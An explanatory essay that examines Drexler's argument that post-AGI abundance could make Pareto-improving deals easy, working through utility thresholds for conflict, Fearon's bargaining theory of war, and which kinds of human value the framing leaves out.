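# Pareto improvements and abundance after AGI: the case for easy cooperation and the values it leaves out

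## What is the claim that abundance can make everyone better off?

Some writers argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any task a person can, could make the world so rich that rival states, social classes and moral movements would have little left to fight over. The simplest version of the argument is that if AI multiplies the world's resources a thousandfold, they could be divided in a way that every party prefers to the present.

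Abundance can make everyone better off because it can give each party more without taking anything from the others. If everyone had a thousand times what they hold now, the billionaire and the smallholder would both be richer, and nobody would have lost anything. The parties don't need to like one another or agree about justice. They do need to judge the result by their own holdings and prefer more to less, and people with certain kinds of aims do neither.

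### Pareto improvements and the baseline

Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement*, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off, by each party's own judgement. Gains and losses are measured against a *baseline*, such as today's holdings. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* when no further Pareto improvement is possible, so one party can gain only if another loses.

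Suppose Ann harvests 80 sacks of grain a year and Ben harvests 20, and each wants as much grain as possible. They then get a machine that raises their joint harvest from 100 sacks to 150. Giving Ann 100 sacks and Ben 50 is a Pareto improvement on the baseline of 80 and 20. Giving Ann 135 and Ben 15 is not, because Ben loses five sacks. If Ann takes 90 and Ben 40 while 20 sacks rot in the barn, both are better off than before, but the outcome is not efficient, because either could have had the rotting grain without leaving the other with less. An outcome can be efficient but unfair. If Ann takes all 150 sacks, Ben starves, but the outcome is efficient because he could get grain only if Ann had less.

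Many divisions pass the Pareto test. Any split of the full harvest that gives Ann at least 80 sacks and Ben at least 20 is an improvement on the baseline, so Ann could end up with anywhere from 80 to 130. Both farmers can welcome the machine and still quarrel over how to divide the 50 extra sacks, because the criterion does not rank the acceptable splits.

More growth makes Pareto improvements easier to find, but it also makes the criterion a poorer guide to choosing among them. If the total grows by a factor *k*, protecting the baseline takes 1/*k* of the new total, and the criterion doesn't determine how to divide the remaining (*k* − 1)/*k*. With the machine, *k* is 1.5, so a third of the harvest is left open. With a thousandfold increase, 99.9 per cent is left open. Ann could then take 99,980 of 100,000 sacks and leave Ben his old 20, and the change would still count as a Pareto improvement.

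Whether a split makes everyone better off also depends on the baseline. If Ann gets 110 and Ben gets 40, both have more than they did at 80 and 20, but Ben has less than the 50 he would have had if the old harvest had been divided equally.

### Kinds of value

Ann and Ben want only grain, and they always want more of it. Most human wants are less simple, and abundance helps satisfy some of them more than others.

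A value is *satiable* when a limited amount of resources almost fully meets it. The desire for a warm house is satiable, because the first radiator in a cold room matters a great deal and the tenth hardly at all. A value is *linear* when doubling the resources devoted to it is always twice as good. A donor who buys mosquito nets for strangers may think this way. The ten-thousandth child she protects matters to her as much as the first, and if malaria disappeared she would look for another disease to fight. Selfish wants can also be linear. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, gives examples. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or might want to collect galaxies as other people collect stamps.

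A *positional good* is valuable to its holder because he has more than others or ranks above them. The best house in the street is an example, because it loses that status if a neighbour builds a better one. A *universalist value* is about how everyone lives, or what becomes of the whole universe, rather than the holder's own life or community. A vegetarian who wants every slaughterhouse to close, including those in countries she will never visit, holds such a value. A *collective good* is one that people can only provide or enjoy together, such as a choir, which nobody can have alone, however rich they are.

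The terms overlap because "satiable" and "linear" describe how much someone values an additional unit of resources, while the others describe what the person wants. The vegetarian's aim is universalist, and also satiable if closing the last slaughterhouse would satisfy her. The donor's aim is linear, and also universalist if she cares about children everywhere.

### From Hume to Forethought

The idea that abundance would end disputes over property is much older than AI. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a world in which nature supplies everyone, without labour, with whatever they could desire. Nobody there would have reason to call an object "mine", since they could replace it by reaching out. Justice, by which Hume chiefly meant the rules of property, would be "totally USELESS". He thought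 parts of the real world already showed this. People leave air and water in common because they are so plentiful, and they treat land the same way in fertile countries with few inhabitants.

Extreme want had the same effect in Hume's account. After a shipwreck, people grab what they need to survive, and no one blames them. Rules of property belong to the ordinary condition between these extremes, where goods are scarce but work and cooperation can produce more. In his terms, the argument about AI is that technology could bring humanity most of the way to the extreme of abundance.

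Hume's example supports that argument less than it seems to. He supposed that everyone already had all that his "most voracious appetites" could want, which assumes that wants run out. A thousandfold increase in resources is finite, and someone whose values are linear in resources could use all of it. Air is free partly because nobody gains status by breathing more of it than others do. Hume observed that when the poets described a golden age of rivers running with wine and milk, they also removed avarice, ambition, cruelty and selfishness from the human heart, and he counted that as the greater blessing.

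The engineer Eric Drexler named the modern argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), a talk he gave in London to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. "Paretotopia" is his word for reachable futures that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present. He argued that once people expect growth on the scale of a thousandfold, a party that already expects a reasonable share would gain little by seizing nearly everything and could lose a great deal by trying. The abundance he described was unequal: billionaires would stay on top and build starships, while the poorest people would stay at the bottom and have only orbital spacecraft. He wanted policies that the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor could all accept, and he thought people should start drafting them before the growth arrived, while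 governments still considered the subject fanciful.

Drexler's standard is looser than Pareto's. In the talk he spoke of futures that "more or less everyone" would prefer, and a written version, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, describes outcomes in which "(almost) everyone is better off, and (almost) no one is worse off". The "almost" is sensible, because under a strict test one person among eight billion could block any plan. But it also means someone has to decide whose losses to ignore, and people with unusual values are the most likely to have theirs ignored.

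Forethought's 2025 essay extended the discussion from resources to moral disagreement. It considered a society in which most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of world, while a minority of total utilitarians wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing. If the majority had the Milky Way and the minority had every other galaxy within reach, each group would get close to the best future it can conceive of. Forethought's main ground for hope is *moral trade*, or exchange between moral views, though it doubts that such trade achieves much when the prevailing views are all linear.

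Forethought continued this work in two 2026 pieces. *Viatopia* includes material abundance and the ability to reap gains from trade in a provisional list of things that would benefit a society whatever future its members were aiming at. The list is modelled on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things a rational person wants whatever else they want. *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses outcomes that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but that each of them would rather someone else paid for.

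### What AI companies promise

Heads of AI companies now promise abundance to the general public, usually without mentioning the bargaining. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, predicted in his June 2025 post *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He wrote that "with abundant intelligence and energy (and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else." A richer world is a Pareto improvement only if nobody ends up worse off, and that depends mostly on the governance he mentions in parentheses. The post does say that society must make superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, widely and cheaply available once the technology is safe.

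A year later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit*, "Everyone should have an opportunity for a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates." An opportunity for a share is less than a share, and even a share could leave some people worse off than they are today. They also warn that such technologies can concentrate power as well as spread it. Tesla, a carmaker that is also building humanoid robots, uses the boldest language. Its *Master Plan Part IV* (2025) declares that "Growth is infinite" and looks forward to the "elimination of scarcity".

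Altman has since qualified the promise. The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026) quotes him at an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that November, saying that costs could fall in almost every way except that "atoms are still atoms". He called power the dominant constraint on how much AI the world can use. A thousandfold increase in resources has to include physical things as well as software, and cheap intelligence does not by itself produce more beachfront or copper. These forecasts come from people with a product to sell, but they show that the premise of the argument is now discussed outside academia.

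### AI as a means of making deals

Wealth widens the range of divisions that everyone could accept, but the parties still have to discover that such a deal exists, agree on its terms and trust each other to keep them. Failure at any of these steps can prevent a bargain that would have helped them all.

Advanced AI might make each step easier. Forethought's 2025 essay describes a future in which a vast number of AI delegates have ample time to search for arrangements that benefit everyone, using resources worth far less than the gains. It also predicts that superintelligence will make "iron-clad contracts" possible, which would remove the need for trust. For instance, two hostile states might both prefer to disarm but be unable to check on each other. An agreement that is worthless today might hold if an AI system that both states had inspected could monitor their arsenals.

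Drexler made a similar point in 2018, when he described agreements that nobody could make without strong AI to implement them. He also hoped for defences that threaten no one. States often arm because a rival's defensive weapons look like preparations for attack, and the rival then arms in response. A system that could only defend would give both states a way to end the arms race.

This part of the argument is separate from the part about wealth. Self-enforcing contracts could settle many old disputes without making the world any richer, and even great wealth might not prevent war if nobody believed each other's promises. This part is also more speculative, because it depends on the abilities of systems that nobody has built yet. Forethought itself had become less confident by 2026. It had at first expected AI-backed voluntary contracts to pay for goods that many people want on moral grounds,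 but came to think the temptation to let others pay was "surprisingly hard to escape". It noted that technology might add to this temptation, because people could alter their own minds so that they no longer cared about the good and so owed nothing towards it.

### Which values the framing suits

Suppose, though, that the wealth arrives, the contracts hold, and everyone's holdings are multiplied by a thousand, as in the one-line proof. The people from the earlier examples fare very differently. Whoever wanted a warm house has one. The donor can help a thousand times as many strangers. The owner of the best house in the street still owns it, and the envious neighbour is still second. The choir may lose singers who can now afford to live wherever they like. The vegetarian could well be worse off than before, since the people who run slaughterhouses are a thousand times richer too. If she is,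 the proportional split is not a Pareto improvement, because a Pareto improvement must leave no one worse off by their own judgement.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* concedes some of this. It grants that a resource-centred framework "can capture only one facet of a complex reality" and names the wish for power over others as a remaining problem. But Ann's sacks and Drexler's thousandfold increase still measure people's positions by what they hold. That is fair for someone whose wants are private, but it works poorly for someone who cares about the lives of strangers or about a way of life she shares with others. A settlement reached on those terms might therefore favour people whose values are easiest to count.

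## How does the Paretotopia argument work, and when do its numbers hold?

Even parties who care only about their own holdings can have a reason to fight over growing wealth, because the winner may end up with far more than a fair share. Drexler argues that enormous growth weakens this reason so much that fighting is no longer worth the risk. He supports this with a small mathematical model, which he presented in his 2018 talk and explained more fully in the August 2024 written version. Whether the model supports his claim depends on how quickly extra wealth matters less to a party as it gets richer, and on what happens to a party that fights and loses.

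### Two parties and a growing pie

In Drexler's example, parties A and B each hold half a unit of resources, so the total is 1. If the total stays at 1, A can gain only what B loses. Drexler then raises the total, to 1.5 in one case and 1,000 in another, and compares an even split with one in which A takes 90 per cent.

Drexler measures *utility*, what a holding is worth to its owner, by the logarithm of the holding, so every doubling is worth the same. In his example, a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as a rise from $100 million to $200 million. A party whose holding goes from 0.5 to *x* gains ln(*x*/0.5), where ln is the natural logarithm. If the total grows to 1.5, party A gains ln(1.5), or 0.41, with half of it (0.75), and ln(2.7), or 0.99, with 90 per cent (1.35).

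Drexler draws these relations as curves. In numbers, A's gain or loss compared with today is:

| Total | A gets half | A gets 90% | A gets 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| 1.5 | +0.41 | +0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 | +6.91 | +7.50 | +5.30 |

If the total is 1.5 units, taking 90 per cent instead of half more than doubles A's gain, but it leaves B with 0.15 units, less than a third of what B holds now. If the total is 1,000 units, taking 90 per cent raises A's gain by only 8.5 per cent, from 6.91 to 7.50, and B still gets 100 units, two hundred times what B holds now.

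Drexler pointed out in the talk that the size of the pie determines which is worse for B: A taking all the gains, or A taking 90 per cent of the total. If A takes all the gains, B keeps its original 0.5. With a total of 1.5, that is better for B than the 0.15 it would have if A took 90 per cent. With a total of 1,000, it is much worse, because A gets 999.5 and B gets 0.5 instead of 100. The two outcomes are the same at a total of 5, where a tenth of the pie is 0.5. Fivefold growth is therefore enough for A to take 90 per cent without making B poorer than today. Drexler needs the rest of the thousandfold increase to make A content with half, which is harder.

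On his own measure, growth doesn't make A any less keen on the bigger share. The gap between getting half and getting 90 per cent is 0.59 in every row of the table, because ln(0.9*Q*) − ln(0.5*Q*) = ln(1.8) whatever the total *Q*. Growth shrinks the gap only relative to A's total gain, which matters to the choice only if A could lose it by reaching for more.

Drexler thinks A could lose by trying to take nearly everything. "Greed brings risk," he said in the talk, arguing that the attempt would provoke a conflict that a reasonable offer would not, and that this risk gives the attempt a negative expected value. The 2024 article adds that the losses might extend to "global destruction". Neither the talk nor the article gives the odds at which a party should stop fighting and settle.

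### The odds at which fighting pays

The odds are easy to work out. Suppose A can either accept half of the enlarged pie or fight for 90 per cent of it, with a chance *p* of winning. Write *u* for utility. Fighting has the higher expected value if

*p* × *u*(win) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(lose) > *u*(half).

Rearranged, this means that A should fight if *p* is greater than

[*u*(half) − *u*(lose)] ÷ [*u*(win) − *u*(lose)].

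The top line is how much worse losing is for A than accepting half, and the bottom line is how much worse losing is for A than winning.

Suppose that defeat sends A back to today's 0.5 and that utility is logarithmic. A should then fight only if its chance of winning exceeds its gain from cooperating divided by its gain from winning, both given in the table. At 1.5, that threshold is 0.41 ÷ 0.99, or 41 per cent. At 1,000, it is 6.91 ÷ 7.50, or 92 per cent. Many governments might take the gamble at 1.5, but very few would at 1,000.

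The logarithm is only one possible measure of utility. For a party with linear values, such as the galaxy collector, utility is the amount held. Its threshold at 1.5 is (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1.35 − 0.5), or 29 per cent, and at 1,000 it is 499.5 ÷ 899.5, or 56 per cent. The value of extra wealth could also fall faster than the logarithm implies. If a party's utility is −1/*x*, it rises from −2 at today's 0.5 towards a ceiling of 0, so most of the possible gain comes early. Half of 1.5 gives a utility of −1.33 and 90 per cent gives −0.74, so the threshold is 0.67 ÷ 1.26, or 53 per cent. At 1,000 the threshold is 1.998 ÷ 1.9989, or 99.96 per cent.

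Suppose instead that the loser keeps a tenth of the enlarged pie. The linear party's threshold is (0.5 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1), or 50 per cent. The logarithmic party's is ln(5) ÷ ln(9), or 73 per cent. For −1/*x*, half the pie is worth −2, a tenth is worth −10 and nine-tenths is worth −1.11, each divided by the pie's total size, so the threshold is 8 ÷ 8.89, or 90 per cent. None of these thresholds depends on the total, because it cancels out of each calculation.

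| What the loser gets | Total | Linear | Logarithmic | −1/*x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's 0.5 | 1.5 | 29% | 41% | 53% |
| Today's 0.5 | 1,000 | 56% | 92% | 99.96% |
| A tenth of the pie | 1.5 | 50% | 73% | 90% |
| A tenth of the pie | 1,000 | 50% | 73% | 90% |

The thresholds rise in the upper half of the table because defeat becomes relatively worse. Today's 0.5 is a third of a pie of 1.5, so a defeated party loses little compared with an even split, but it is only 0.05% of a pie of 1,000. If the loser's portion grows in proportion to the pie, the threshold odds don't change. On any of these three measures, abundance discourages fighting only where fighting puts the growth at risk.

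A real war might threaten the growth without being certain to destroy it. A strong state might expect to win nine times in ten, taking nine-tenths of the pie if it won and a tenth if it lost, but know that any fight could wreck the new economy and send both sides back to 0.5. With logarithmic utility, set to zero at 0.5, and a total of 1,000, a fight that spares the growth is worth an average of 0.9 × 7.50 + 0.1 × 5.30, or 7.28, while accepting half is worth a certain 6.91. The state should therefore fight only if the growth would survive at least 95 per cent of the time (6.91 ÷ 7.28), so a 6 per cent risk of wreckage is enough to deter it. With a total of 1.5, deterring it would take a risk of about 48 per cent. Drexler's argument works best in this setting, which is plausible because factories and data centres are obvious targets. For a party with linear utility, raising the total from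 1.5 to 1,000 lowers the tolerable risk only from 66 to 39 per cent.

Other kinds of war damage don't support his argument in the same way. Fighting that destroys a fixed fraction of the pie deters A equally at every size, but if each side loses a fixed amount, growth weakens the deterrent. Suppose each side loses 0.1 units and the loser otherwise keeps its tenth of the pie. A party with logarithmic utility then needs an 84 per cent chance of winning to choose war when the pie is 1.5 units, but only 73 per cent when it is 1,000, because 0.1 units is then a negligible part of either side's share.

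Growth beyond a thousandfold cannot make up for linear values either. Even if defeat sends the loser back to 0.5, the linear threshold never exceeds five-ninths, or 55.6 per cent, however much resources grow. The logarithmic threshold approaches 100 per cent, but slowly, rising from 92 per cent with thousandfold growth to only 96 per cent with millionfold growth.

Logarithmic utility is harder to apply to total ruin. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a party with strictly logarithmic utility would refuse any gamble with even a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving it with nothing. People accept small risks of death every time they drive to work, so a measure that forbids such risks can't be a good guide to what states will risk, even though it would settle the matter in Drexler's favour.

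### Judging from where people stand today

A logarithmic utility function gives equal value to equal proportional gains at any level of wealth, a difficulty Drexler addresses in a footnote. He asks the reader to imagine someone with $100,000 a year to spend on personal consumption, who chooses between $100,000 and $200,000 in one scenario and between $100 million and $200 million in another. The difference is a doubling in both cases, so it has the same logarithmic value, but Drexler thinks most people would be far more eager to double what they have now than to double a windfall that had already changed their lives. He concludes that a fixed utility function is a poor guide over such a range, because people judge outcomes relative to what they already have.

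He offers no data for this, though it is easy to believe. It could mean that utility flattens faster than the logarithm. On the −1/*x* measure, the second doubling in his example is worth a thousandth of the first. The threshold is then 99.96 per cent if defeat means a return to today's holdings, but only 90 per cent, for a pie of any size, if the loser keeps a tenth. A party that cares little about the difference between 500 units and 900 also cares little about the difference between 100 and 500, so both winning and losing matter less to it. The footnote strengthens Drexler's case, but the case still depends on what the loser gets.

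It could also mean that people's preferences change with their circumstances, in which case the restraint may not last. Someone with 0.5 units may see no important difference between 500 and 900. Once she has 500, a rise to 900 is an 80 per cent increase, and she may want it as much as she would now want to go from 0.5 to 0.9. A party could sincerely accept half today and regret it later, so the agreement would have to bind the parties even after their preferences change. This gives Drexler another reason to want terms drafted before the growth arrives.

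Drexler adds a second condition in a footnote. The parties must in effect face a single decision about the whole expansion, because a series of small choices would not carry the same stakes. There is no historical example of such a decision. Drexler puts normal world growth at around 3.5 per cent a year, and at that rate the economy takes 12 years to grow by half and about 200 years to grow a thousandfold. No government plans that far ahead, so AI would have to bring the increase within the period over which leaders make decisions.

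Even very fast growth might reach the parties in instalments, however. Seventeen successive increases of 50 per cent come to almost a thousandfold. Suppose each round starts from equal holdings and the parties look no further than the end of that round. A party with logarithmic utility that risks only the current round's gain then faces the 41 per cent threshold seventeen times, rather than the 92 per cent one. Leaders who think in annual budgets and election cycles could therefore experience an enormous rise in wealth as a series of ordinary disputes over each year's surplus.

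### Satiation, copies and other causes of war

Drexler mentions in one line that some desires are satiable. This supports his conclusion more than the logarithm does. The thresholds in the lower half of the table are constant because, under all three measures, multiplying every outcome by the same number leaves the odds unchanged. That isn't true of a value with a ceiling. Suppose A wants 50 units and has no use for more. Out of 1,000, half is ample and so is a tenth. A gains nothing by winning, so even the slightest harm from war will keep it at peace, even if a defeat would leave it comfortable. Here abundance removes the motive for fighting even if war wouldn't threaten the growth.

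He also expects *non-rivalrous* goods to become more important. These are goods that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else, such as a mathematical proof or the design of a vaccine. Nobody has to divide them, so they aren't part of the model's pie, and a party that mainly wants copies of such goods would find little worth seizing from others.

But plentiful copies can make something else scarce. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026), a commentary on business and pricing, argues that when every company can generate the same offer, customers' attention becomes scarce, and power goes to whoever controls the assistant that filters the options. An hour of someone's attention is rivalrous, like a sack of grain, and the supply is fixed as long as the number of people and the length of the day stay the same. Parties who compete for it are therefore in the first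 row of the model, where the total never grows. Drexler grants that counting attention and market share as resources would not make his framework complete.

He argues that tribes fought because land was limited and their survival depended on it, and that this old competition still underlies quarrels over religion, ethnicity, grievance and security. But he concedes that over thousands of years those quarrels have come to persist independently of it. Even if competition for resources vanished completely, he writes, "its effects would persist indefinitely." The model can therefore show, at most, that one motive for conflict would weaken.

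Drexler says that the model does not address the upheaval that great technological power would bring, and that whether any realistic future, taken as a whole, is preferable to the present is "in practice a moot point". The omission is awkward because many of the people who are supposed to prefer a Paretotopian future would want to know about the upheaval before deciding whether they do.

### Later versions and responses

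Drexler returned to the argument twice in May 2025 on his blog, *AI Prospects*, this time applying it to great powers in an AI arms race. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) he replaces the pie with a table of payoffs. If two rival states cooperate on defence, each gets +95. If one achieves domination, it gets +100 and the other gets −100. If both pursue domination, each faces an uncertain "±100?". A state that treats the contest as a gamble between victory and defeat should prefer it to cooperation only if 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) is greater than 95, which means its chance of winning, *p*, must be more than 97.5 per cent.

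The threshold is high mainly because defeat scores −100. Drexler assumes that the loser ends up far worse off than today, as a conquered country might. In the 2024 model, a loser who kept a tenth of a pie a thousand times larger than today's would score about +71 on a scale where the winner scores 100. Replacing −100 with +71 lowers the threshold to 83 per cent. The small difference between 95 and 100 also matters. According to a footnote, it is based on material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary, reclaiming sacred national soil, etc." If those joys made victory worth 200, a state would need only a 65 per cent chance of winning, even if defeat still scored −100.

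In the other essay, *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler argues that no state can be confident of victory, because it can't know what its rivals have built in secret or stolen, or how a war between AI systems would go. He gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that went undetected inside critical American infrastructure for years. This is a good argument when combined with the thresholds. A logarithmic party that expects to lose the whole expansion if defeated needs a 92 per cent chance of winning, which few general staffs could honestly promise. A linear party in the same position needs 56 per cent, and it could be deeply uncertain and still estimate its chances at 60.

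Both sides can also overestimate their chances of winning. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states might go to war because each believes its chances are good. Two states with linear values would need only modest optimism, with each putting its chances at 57 per cent. If both have logarithmic values and fear losing everything, each would have to be almost certain of winning, so at least one would have to be badly mistaken.

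Rendall and colleagues cite Drexler for the possibility that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, and point readers to a forthcoming article by Jens Jørund Tyssedal, *The mirage of abundance*, for the opposing view. Their own concern is uneven growth. They note that students of war since Thucydides have blamed wars on the shifts in power that occur when one state grows faster than another. Drexler's two parties, by contrast, start equal and grow at the same rate in his peaceful outcome.

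He stated his conclusion more cautiously in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on the blog series, writing that the prospect of abundance "can't eliminate competition, but can blunt incentives for existential gambles". A footnote lists the conditions: logarithmic utility, greatly expanded gains and one large move instead of many small steps. He adds that abundance changes what states want without making them secure from one another. This narrower claim fits the arithmetic well, since a party that takes an existential gamble risks losing the growth itself.

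*How and why to read Drexler on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends his work but lists questions on which he says little, including how far economic power will concentrate and how a world with such capabilities might go badly wrong. It also asks which concrete actions would count as steps towards a Paretotopian world. Concentration matters to the model because a state or company far ahead of everyone else might correctly put its chance of winning above 92 per cent.

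A commenter on the essay cited a comparison of predictions that seven futurists made in 1995, in which Drexler came last. He had expected that by 2026 people would be reviving frozen bodies and running much of the economy outside the solar system. Defenders replied that Drexler has almost stopped attaching dates to technologies and should be read for what is possible. But timing matters a good deal for this argument, because restraint depends on what the parties expect before the wealth exists. A government that expects 50 per cent growth will act on the 1.5 row of the table, even if the thousandfold increase is coming.

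## If a deal would benefit everyone, why might it still fail?

In the calculations above, party A had to choose between half the pie and a fight, but real negotiators can propose other splits. A state that expects to win a war nine times in ten can demand more than half without attacking, and the weaker side would be wise to agree. James Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that, under fairly weak assumptions, some peaceful settlement is better than war for both sides, however unequal they are. We then need to explain why they sometimes fail to reach it.

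In his example, two players can divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Any split that gives each player more than $30 is therefore better for both.

More generally, suppose A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cause losses of *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, measured as fractions of what is at stake. If both value the stake linearly, A prefers any share above *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to war, and B prefers any settlement that gives A less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The gap between these limits is the *bargaining range*. A's strength moves the range up or down, but the range exists as long as war would cause losses to at least one side. Risk aversion makes it wider.

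The range of deals that both players prefer to fighting widens with wealth only if the cost of fighting grows too. If the prize rises from $100 to $100,000 but a fight still costs each player $20, each prefers peace only if they get more than $49,980, so the range is still $40 wide. If a fight would instead cost each player a fifth of the prize, the range grows to $40,000.

Fearon gave three reasons why rational states might fail to reach a deal they both prefer to war. They may have secrets and a motive to bluff, they may be unable to trust each other's promises, or they may be fighting over something they can't divide. Abundance helps most with the third, which he thought the least important.

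### Secrets and bluffing

If each player in the $100 example is certain of winning, each expects to gain $80 from a fight, and no split can give both that much. The range of acceptable splits disappears when their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140 per cent. With a prize of $100,000 and the same $20 costs, that threshold falls to 100.04 per cent, so two rivals with linear values who each put their chances at 51 per cent could not reach a deal.

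The two sides could try to correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it to prove them.

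AI may make this worse, because demonstrating a capability can help a rival copy it. Tom Davidson gives an example in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, the announcement and a graph of its performance made similar systems much easier to build.

AI might also offer a remedy. *Defense favoured coordination*, a set of design sketches for near-term tools, proposes secure AI intermediaries with which people could share sensitive information without wider disclosure. Two states might use one to check each other's strength without revealing how they achieved it. This benefit would come from AI rather than from wealth, and both states would have to trust the intermediary and act on the information it provided. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their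 own chances of victory after seeing a rival stand firm.

Secrets don't usually lead to war, however. In *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, Gartzke argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compared explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying dangerous conditions than for predicting wars.

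### When one side is about to become much stronger

Even states with no secrets may be unable to make a deal if one of them will soon have the power to break it. Fearon showed this with a model of preventive war, illustrated here with round numbers. Two equally strong states contest a territory that yields 100 units of income a year. Each values a year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, so the whole future stream is worth 1,000 today. A war would cost each side 100, and the winner would keep the territory for good. With an even chance of winning, each state values fighting at 400, so both would prefer to share the income equally for ever, which is worth 500 to each.

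Next year, however, A's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent and stay there. Fighting will then be worth nothing to B, because a 10 per cent chance of winning 1,000 only covers the cost of the war. A will be able to demand all the income, and B will have to give way. The most A can offer now is all of this year's 100, which is less than the 400 B can expect from fighting at once. A would gladly promise to keep sharing the income in later years, but nobody can enforce that promise.

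In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. B can have this fear without expecting an invasion or thinking A is wicked. Fearon saw the same fear in 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but it would have had good reason to break that promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubted that this fear alone could have caused the war, though it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

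Abundance can make the declining side much easier to satisfy. Take the earlier pie, where the winner of a war gets nine-tenths and the loser returns to today's 0.5 units, and suppose B has an even chance of winning if it fights now. This is the share B would need to be sure of keeping in order to prefer peace:

| Total | Logarithmic B | Linear B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 55% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | 45% |

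The fall from 55 to 2.1 per cent strongly supports Drexler, at least for parties with logarithmic utility. But B has to be sure of getting its 2.1 per cent. If A becomes strong enough to take everything, a promise to leave B a small share is no easier to enforce than a promise to leave it half.

AI could produce shifts in power much larger than the one Germany feared. Countries that grow at the same steady percentage rate keep the same relative sizes. Davidson argues that after AGI, growth might itself speed up as economies grow, because output could buy more machines that do the work of people. In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, which gives

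*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> ÷ (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*),

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is its starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Suppose A starts with 60 units and B with 40, and they don't trade or copy each other's technology. By the time A has grown 61-fold, B has nearly tripled its output, but its share of the total has fallen from 40 per cent to 3. Neither has attacked or robbed the other, and both are richer than before. Measured by their own holdings, this is a Pareto improvement, but it also produces the kind of shift that gave B a reason to fight.

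Davidson calls his conclusions tentative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. Trade also makes it harder for one country to pull ahead, because the others can form a bloc and grow together, so a leader would need more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, but Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. Together with its allies, it already has more than half.

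Davidson finds one objection to the idea of a country outgrowing the rest most convincing, which is that technology spreads. Countries that are behind can copy discoveries instead of making them, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by helping German manufacturers, for example, build robots in Germany. Washington would have to forbid many profitable sales to stop this. Davidson thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a concerted effort to stop technology spreading, most likely by America and its allies extending their existing limits on chip exports. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought copying might stop sooner, because once AI systems do the research, no human employees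 will know the secrets, and it may be easier to prevent leaks from machines than from people.

Davidson sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. They might well do so under Fearon's theory, which *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses to argue that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence.

The leader could reduce the danger by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon points out that European powers expected a state that gained territory to allow its rivals compensating gains, which made the rivals less inclined to attack. Sharing AI technology could do the same. But a concession that makes the other side stronger can lead to further demands. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Winter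 War followed. Sharing advanced chips carries the same risk, since a country that receives them can bargain harder next time.

### Defence between unequal parties

Drexler hopes to escape this problem by making it very hard for a strong state to use its strength against a weak one. In Fearon's framework, good defences make peace easier. Suppose two states dispute 100 units, each would lose 20 by fighting, whether or not it won, and whoever strikes first wins 80 per cent of the time. Each will attack unless it gets at least 60 units, so no division of the 100 will satisfy both. If the attacker wins only 20 per cent of the time, neither can gain by attacking, and both will accept any division.

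In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler claims that defence can be stable even between parties with very unequal resources, so that one party's wealth "need not threaten the security of another". He calls this central to his vision but doesn't argue for it there. *Coercive Cooperation* gives more of the argument, saying that advanced AI would let states build defensive weapons in huge numbers, strictly limit what those weapons could do, and let rivals verify the limits. Drexler draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that states have least to fear from one another when defence is stronger than attack and they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

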